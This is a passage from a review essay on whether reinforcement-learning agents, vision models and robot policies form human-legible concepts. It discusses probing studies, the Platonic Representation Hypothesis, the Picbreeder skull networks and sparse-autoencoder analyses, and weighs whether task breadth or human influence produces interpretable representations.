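Some of the agents had learned almost nothing from reward. They scored zero on average in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, and −10 in Private Eye. Without these four games, the averages are 0.29 for the reward-trained encoders, 0.35 for the untrained network and 0.59 for ST-DIM. The reward-trained encoders then trail the untrained network by about half as much as before, but they trail ST-DIM by nearly the same amount.

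Weak play can't explain the low probe scores in Pong, where the agent won every game 21–0. It must have used the ball's position, yet the probes scored 0.09 on its features, compared with 0.10 on the untrained network's and 0.79 on ST-DIM's. The likely reason is that each probe has to pick the exact value of a byte out of 256 possibilities, and a near miss counts as wrong. A Pong player mainly needs to know whether the ball will arrive above or below the paddle. An encoder that stored only this would support perfect play but fail the test, even though people would understand the concept it stored.

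The choice of layer to probe makes such an outcome more likely. In the PPO agents, only one linear layer separates the probed layer from the choice of action, so it may encode what to do instead of the positions that decision is based on. AlphaZero's later blocks lost some simple information in this way, and the clearest features in the CoinRun agents were in a middle layer. Probes on the earlier layers of the Atari agents might have found much more. ST-DIM also has an advantage because its objective uses a bilinear comparison, which encourages linearly readable features.

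The test also compares ST-DIM's encoder, which never chose an action, with an agent trained by PPO. The encoder learned from frames that other programs had collected, and it might represent the ball less well if it also had to learn to play. The comparison therefore shows only that, in these games, learning to match successive screens made exact positions and counters easier to read than PPO did, at least in the encoder's last layer.

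### From game variables to usefulness

Later benchmarks moved away from human concepts. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) probed encoders for whether the current state brings a reward and which action an expert would take. They objected to probing for game variables because someone has to label them by hand for each game, and because earlier work hadn't shown that high probe scores lead to better play. Across nine Atari games, scores on their reward probe did predict how well an agent would later learn with the encoder.

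That makes it a good test for engineers, but it barely measures legibility. A representation can show that a reward is present without showing why, and an encoder could score well while scrambling everything else on the screen.

*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the same two probes to a larger set of pretraining methods on 26 games. It introduced a method that predicts future representations while keeping its features uncorrelated. Among the methods trained on screens alone, this method had the highest probe scores for reward (67.7 out of 100) and expert actions (25.9), and agents that used it also played best. The study doesn't report probe scores for the baseline without pretraining, so even on these measures it doesn't compare pretrained encoders with one that learned from reward alone.

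Clusters in a representation don't necessarily match human concepts. In the same study, Lee and colleagues plotted their encoder's representations of four episodes of Pong and found that frames from the same episode grouped together, which is not how a player would sort them. A rival method spread the frames out more evenly but led to worse play. Keeping features uncorrelated doesn't give them separate meanings either, because uncorrelated features of equal variance remain uncorrelated after any rotation.

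### Curious agents in CoinRun

Pandey more directly compares curious agents with agents driven by the game's reward. Pandey trained five agents for a million steps each on ten CoinRun levels, far too few to keep an agent from memorising them. Three received a curiosity bonus, such as ICM, which rewards an agent when the next screen differs from its prediction, or RND, which rewards it for screens on which it can't yet predict the output of a fixed random network.

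To measure how well organised the representations were, Pandey used the *silhouette score*. For one point, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A point that scores 0.46 is about 1.9 times as far from the other cluster as from its own, and a point that scores 0.28 is about 1.4 times as far.

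| Agent | Curiosity bonus | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 0.28 |
| PPO | No | 0.34 |
| RND | Yes | 0.39 |
| PPO with a transformer and RND | Yes | 0.42 |
| ICM | Yes | 0.46 |

The curious agents have the three highest scores, and Pandey concludes that curiosity leads to richer internal representations. But Pandey computed the scores by training a separate autoencoder on the screens that each agent had seen and clustering that autoencoder's representations, so they describe the agents' experience rather than their networks. An agent that explores more will see more of each level, and those screens may fall into clearer groups even if the agent represents them badly. The clusters might also just correspond to the ten levels, whose backgrounds can differ.

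The study also doesn't establish that the curious agents learned without the game's reward. It plots the curiosity bonus, the game's reward and their total, but doesn't state that training excluded the game's reward. If the agents learned from the total, the study compares training on the game's reward with training on the same reward plus a curiosity bonus.

Some of Pandey's evidence comes from the agents themselves. Heat maps of which parts of the screen affected their outputs became increasingly concentrated on platform edges and objects to collect for ICM, but stayed scattered for DQN. DQN played poorly, however, so this contrast may reflect skill more than curiosity. PPO is a fairer comparison because it played well. Its heat maps covered 31.5% of the screen, against 33.0% for RND and 37.6% for ICM, but coverage doesn't show whether an agent represents the screen in human terms.

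### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same agent twice, once with a reward for a single task and once without it, brings both versions to similar skill, and probes both for human concepts. The appendix by Anand and colleagues comes closest, with matching encoders, games and probes, but its reward-free encoders don't act. Studies of behavioral foundation models use agents that act, but evaluate them almost entirely on performance.

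The exception is a measurement that Nakshbandi and colleagues made for another purpose. They checked how closely an agent's estimated reward followed its distance from the goal, which in effect tests whether the task encoder made a human concept readable. They compared a dense encoder with a sparse one, both trained without reward. Repeating the measurement on an agent trained for one goal would begin to fill the gap in evidence, but that agent would need its own probe because single-reward training doesn't supply one.

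## Whether human concepts come from breadth or from human influence

Even without that comparison, researchers can test whether a representation suited to many tasks will resemble the human one, which is a premise of the case for task-general pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from networks that process images or text, draw pictures or control robots. People supplied the data, categories or preferences for nearly all of these networks.

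### Why more tasks might leave fewer representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall.

Their multi-task argument is a matter of counting. Let Sᵢ be the set of representations that are good enough for task *i*. A network that has to solve *N* tasks needs a representation in

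S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N

Adding a task can shrink the set of representations that work for every task, but can't enlarge it. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to find one of the remaining representations, and that training favours simpler ones. They count predicting text as many tasks, so their argument also applies to language models.

The counting argument is sound, but it doesn't narrow the options to a single representation. In the corridor with 16 states, the tasks of reaching the end, lighting the lamp and painting the walls together rule out any representation that merges two states. The remaining options include a representation with separate neurons for position, lamp and colour, one with a neuron for each of the 16 states, and every rotation of either. The choice among these has to come from a preference for simplicity, and a representation that is simple for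 a network may not be simple for a person.

Huh and colleagues measured convergence by finding each item's nearest neighbours in two networks and counting the share that both networks had in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. The score for this resemblance reached only 0.16 out of 1, which would mean 1.6 shared neighbours if each item had ten. Two networks that arranged 1,000 items at random would share about 0.1 neighbours per item, so the agreement is above chance but small. The team leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

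They also found that CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, resembled language models more than other vision networks did, but lost some of this resemblance after further training on a single classification task. The further training both narrowed the task and replaced captions with category labels, so the loss could come from less breadth or from less human language.

### A model of which world?

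Huh and colleagues propose a candidate for the end point. They consider an idealised world of separate events, in which every observation identifies exactly one event. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In this world, the similarity that such a network assigns to *a* and *b* ends up, apart from a constant, as

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

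where P(a, b) is the probability of finding *a* and *b* close together. The formula gives a high value to things that occur together more often than chance would predict. When the team applied it to colours in photographs, it recovered roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, and language models gave a similar arrangement. Some human-like structure can therefore come from statistics, without anyone teaching it.

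The same formula shows how a correct model of the data can differ from a human concept. Suppose a coin is in view 10% of the time in CoinRun, and so is an end wall. If the coin is always at the wall, they appear together 10% of the time, and K is log(0.1/0.01), or about 2.3. If the game placed them independently, they would appear together 1% of the time, and K would be 0. When the coin is always at the wall, an agent that follows the formula places coins and walls close together in its representation, which is correct for that game. A human player treats them as separate concepts because they have seen coins elsewhere.

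*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the structure that generates their observations. This reading fits the example. It implies that an agent's concepts should match ours to the extent that its world resembles ours, so training on more tasks in the same odd world may not be enough to make them match.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to convergence. Models given different information can't fully converge, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Special-purpose systems may learn shortcuts detached from reality. Robotics doesn't yet have a standard way to represent the world. They also note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

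Work from 2026 makes the convergence itself look weaker. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), compared similarity scores with those expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for chance largely removed the rise in CKA with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Park's small text models grew more alike as Park added tasks, so convergence can happen, but it seems to be looser in large networks than the hypothesis suggests.

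Language models also converge mainly in the layers that process the input, which is little help to anyone trying to understand a model's decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found this pattern when comparing models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models resembled one another even more than trained ones did, so much of the similarity must come from their shared architecture. If agents also converge mainly in how they process input, two of them could represent a maze similarly and still choose their moves in very different ways.

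### Comparing networks with people

In the 2022 odd-one-out study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a network's training data and objective affected how closely its choices matched people's, but its size didn't. Accuracy on the standard image-classification test also barely predicted the match (a correlation of 0.10).

The networks that came closest to people's choices had learned from captioned images or from a huge labelled collection. After a linear transformation fitted to human answers, they matched those choices 60–61.5% of the time. A model built directly from human answers reached 64%, closer to the 67% ceiling. Results differed little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the team doubted that more data would close the gap.

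Agreement also depended on the concept. Networks represented food and animals well, but did worse on sports equipment and on objects associated with royalty. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, but people group them because they know about kings. A network trained only on pictures has little information from which to learn that grouping. Networks trained on captions or on the huge labelled collection did much better than the others on sports equipment.

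Later work found a different result for network size. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked people to learn a hidden rule from examples, for instance that one cartoon dinosaur likes metallic gifts and another doesn't. Every picture was new, so people couldn't succeed by memorising. For each of 86 networks, the team trained a linear model on the network's representations of the same pictures, in the same order, and tested how well it predicted the person's next choice. Predictions were better for larger networks (a correlation of 0.48) and for networks trained on more images (0.52). CLIP networks took the top seven places in this task and the top six in a similar one with rewards.

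Because CLIP networks also had the most training data, Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same captioned images. Some learned to match each image with its caption, some learned to match altered copies of the same image without using captions, and some did both. At every size, the networks that used captions predicted human choices better than those that didn't, and those that did both predicted best.

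This is some of the clearest evidence that human language makes representations more human-like, because the pictures stayed the same. The success of the networks that did both slightly favours breadth. But the networks that ignored captions had a higher CKA with the human-derived features behind the rules, so even here the answer depends on the measure.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that breadth is responsible. It trained a network on a very narrow task, sorting images into just eight classes. The similarities between images in the network's representation matched human judgements better than those of every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP. However, the classes came from CLIP's representation, so they carried information that CLIP had learned from human captions.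 Training on a few well-chosen human distinctions may bring a network closer to human judgements than training on many arbitrary ones.

Networks can also become human-like in one respect without captions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 vision models on how they group things. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, was the most human-like at judging colour similarity but only average at grouping by meaning, where CLIP was best. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four matched people's errors as closely as people match each other's. A network can therefore be good at a task without solving it the way people do.

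### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can behave identically and still differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of tiny networks, each of which draws one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its complete behaviour can be drawn as a picture too, which nobody can do for the neurons in a language model.

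One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and an algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation by mutating and combining their networks. The site set no target, so someone who started with an egg and noticed a teapot could pursue the teapot. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

The researchers rebuilt the skull network as an ordinary layered network, kept its architecture, and randomized its weights. They then trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, until it drew the same skull.

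A simplified face shows what can differ. Let bump(u) be 1 when u is 0 and fall to 0 by the time u reaches 1 or −1. Two networks could draw eyes at x = −2 and x = 2 as

eyes(x) = bump(|x| − 2)

eyes(x) = bump(x + 2) + bump(x − 2)

The two networks produce identical pictures, but changing a single 2 to a 3 moves both eyes outwards in the first network and only one in the second. The second network also has no neuron for "eye". Its left-eye neuron has a precision of 1 for "eye" but a recall of only one half.

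Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* when it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and *entangled* when things that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent things from affecting each other.

The network that drew the Picbreeder skull came close to that ideal. Its neurons formed 24 distinct images, mostly symmetrical, and some corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The researchers also ran *weight sweeps*, gradually changing one weight and redrawing the picture. One weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neuron images were irregular patchworks. Symmetry appeared only in the output, and changing any weight distorted the skull in ways that were meaningless to a viewer.

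The team tested whether the second network only needed a rotation, like the scrambled monster and pit neurons. It plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and changed many weights at once in random directions, but the difference between the networks persisted. It found the same pattern for two other Picbreeder images. The team compared the networks by looking at pictures rather than by using a score, but it published every sweep so that readers can check its selection.

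Both networks do the same narrow task, so the breadth of the final task can't explain why one of them is easier for humans to understand. The networks differ in how they were trained.

### People chose the pictures

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the search was open-ended. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, then something like a face, and much later the skull. Each new picture reused what its ancestors had. A network trained by gradient descent to produce the skull directly has no such series of earlier pictures to build on.

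But people made every choice, and people like symmetry and faces. They may even have selected for networks that are easy to understand inside, without seeing the insides. If mutating a network changes one recognisable thing at a time, its 15 offspring will include several attractive variations, whereas a visitor will probably abandon a network whose mutations produce mostly noise. After many generations, the surviving networks will tend to have weights that control properties people notice. On this account, the mouth weight exists because visitors kept choosing networks that varied in ways they could appreciate.

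The algorithm is another possible cause. NEAT starts with a very small network and gradually adds neurons, while the gradient-descent network had its full size from the start. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) supports this concern. It found that gradient descent can learn well-organised solutions to Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities.

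Kumar and colleagues respond by citing a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human visitors. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals, so NEAT alone is not enough to produce compact networks. But the experiment both removed the people and added a target, so it can't show which change made the networks larger.

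*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) had vision-language models choose the images instead of people, without adding a target. Changing the weights of a network that drew a skull in this search altered the picture fairly smoothly, and much less destructively than in the gradient-descent network. However, its neurons didn't correspond neatly to eyes or mouths. This suggests that open-ended search or NEAT explains part of the effect and that human choice may explain the rest. But the skull was a different one, and vision-language models learn from human pictures and text, so their choices partly reflect human taste.

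Nobody has tried the experiment that would connect this work most directly with multi-task training. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually a vast number, with an extra input that selects which one to draw. At some point the network might start storing one representation of symmetry for all the skulls, or it might just accumulate more fragments.

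They also give a reason to expect fragments. A language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it needs arithmetic for calculus problems before it has learned a general method for arithmetic. It may therefore develop a separate, makeshift method for those problems. They report a possible symptom in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but correct answers don't show whether it has one method for adding or many.

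This conflicts with the results of Johnston and Fusi, whose networks learned all their tasks at once and arranged the underlying factors neatly. The tasks were equally difficult and all depended on the same five factors. When some tasks build on others, the order of training may matter as much as the number of tasks.

### A penalty for irregular neurons

A study from November 2026 obtained more regular networks with neither human breeders nor an open-ended search. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, introduce the *unified factored organizer*, a second network that trains alongside the main one and tries to compress its activations. The main network minimises

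task error + λ × (organizer's reconstruction error)

In one version, the organizer compresses each neuron's whole image to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Symmetrical or repetitive images are easier to reconstruct than irregular ones, so training pushes the main network to make its neurons regular. The organizer learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it would gradually adapt to the irregular neurons and the pressure on them would disappear.

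Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. Ordinary gradient descent again produced irregular neurons. With an organizer, more neurons were symmetrical and many showed the butterfly's main shape, although the networks drew its small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random start, and the team judged them by eye.

Humans influenced this network too. The butterfly and the network's architecture came from Picbreeder, and the architecture included neurons with built-in symmetrical responses. The researchers also chose the settings by trial and error. But no person or model selected among pictures during training, and the network had only one task.

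| Network | What guided the search | Fixed target? | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder skull | People's choices | No | Regular, with neurons for parts of the face |
| Skull from *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* | Vision-language models' choices | No | Fairly smooth, but no neat parts |
| Woolley and Stanley's networks | NEAT, matching a picture | Yes | More neurons and connections than the originals |
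| Skull from Kumar and colleagues | Gradient descent | Yes | Irregular patchwork |
| Butterfly from Sheppard and colleagues | Gradient descent with an organizer | Yes | More symmetrical, depending on the random start |

To measure an effect on learning, the team also trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems quickly but begin to solve the others only much later, which is known as *grokking*. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run took 98,000 steps to solve 99% of the unseen problems. Adding the fastest organizer reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of 114, although two of the eight runs with the organizer never reached 99%.

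In some versions, even an organizer with fixed random weights more than halved the time, so much of the benefit may come from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck, regardless of what the organizer has learned about regularity. Nobody tested whether the faster transformers were easier for people to interpret. A butterfly's most compressible feature is its symmetry, which people also notice, but the most compressible features of a chess position might mean nothing to a player.

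Sheppard and colleagues argue that when researchers can't understand a network's representation, they have no reliable way to tell whether it is a jumble of shortcuts or is well organised around concepts that people lack. Further training could in principle remove a jumble, but researchers would have to teach people the unfamiliar concepts, as Schut and colleagues tried to do with grandmasters.

### Robots that predict what happens next

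Robot controllers are closer to the agents in question than networks that draw skulls are. A *vision-language-action policy* receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A *world-action model* also learns to predict what will happen, which gives it a broader training signal. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared three vision-language-action policies with four world-action models.

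They trained sparse autoencoders on each policy's activations and sorted the features into three groups. *Memorized* features respond to particular episodes or objects, *reactive* features to the current situation (such as grasping), and *predictive* features to what comes later. To sort thousands of features, they labelled a sample by hand and trained a classifier on seven statistics, including how closely a feature's direction matches the network's later activations.

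| Policy | Use of prediction | Predictive features, current images | Predictive features, imagined future | Memorized features, imagined future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Imagines the future, then chooses actions | 17.0% | 53.2% | 5.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | During training only | 13.2% | 16.9% | 59.8% |
| FastWAM | During training only | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | Predicts future and actions together | 2.7% | 5.9% | 80.0% |
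| Three policies without prediction | None | 0.3–1.2% | – | – |

Every policy that learned to predict had a larger share of predictive features than those that didn't, even in the activations for current images. But a policy's design mattered more than whether it learned to predict. LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy both completed 98% of their tasks, yet over half of LingBot-VA's features for the imagined future were predictive, compared with about 6% for Cosmos Policy. Mai and colleagues describe the information in Cosmos Policy as richer but more entangled. Whether an added learning task produces clear features can therefore depend on the architecture.

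These figures need some caution because LingBot-VA ran on only one of the four task groups used to test the other policies, and a classifier trained on hand labels produced most of the categories. Mai and colleagues call these labels weak and their own evidence associative. A feature can also be predictive without being something people can name, and its label describes when it is active rather than what it represents.

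Sparse autoencoders can also miss information that a robot's policy needs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* replaced the activations in a middle layer of one policy, OpenVLA, with an autoencoder's reconstruction that captured 99.9% of their variation. The robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. The same test did almost no harm to another policy, π0.5. Changing single features in π0.5's vision-language component also barely affected the robot, while changes to the component that produces movements often made it fail completely. A feature in the vision-language component may therefore be easy for people to name but, on its own, barely affect what the robot does.

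That vision-language component is also where human data enters. It is based on PaliGemma, a model that had learned from images and text before it was used to control robots. Other policies build on similar models or on video models. A feature for "mug" in such a robot may have come from captions about mugs rather than from handling mugs in many tasks.

Agents don't always need human data to learn human concepts, as AlphaZero showed, but people also influence training through the tasks they set. They would influence even a robot without pretraining, because they write its instructions. Fetching a mug, washing it and filling it are three tasks that all involve the human concept of a mug, so adding tasks like these increases both breadth and human influence.
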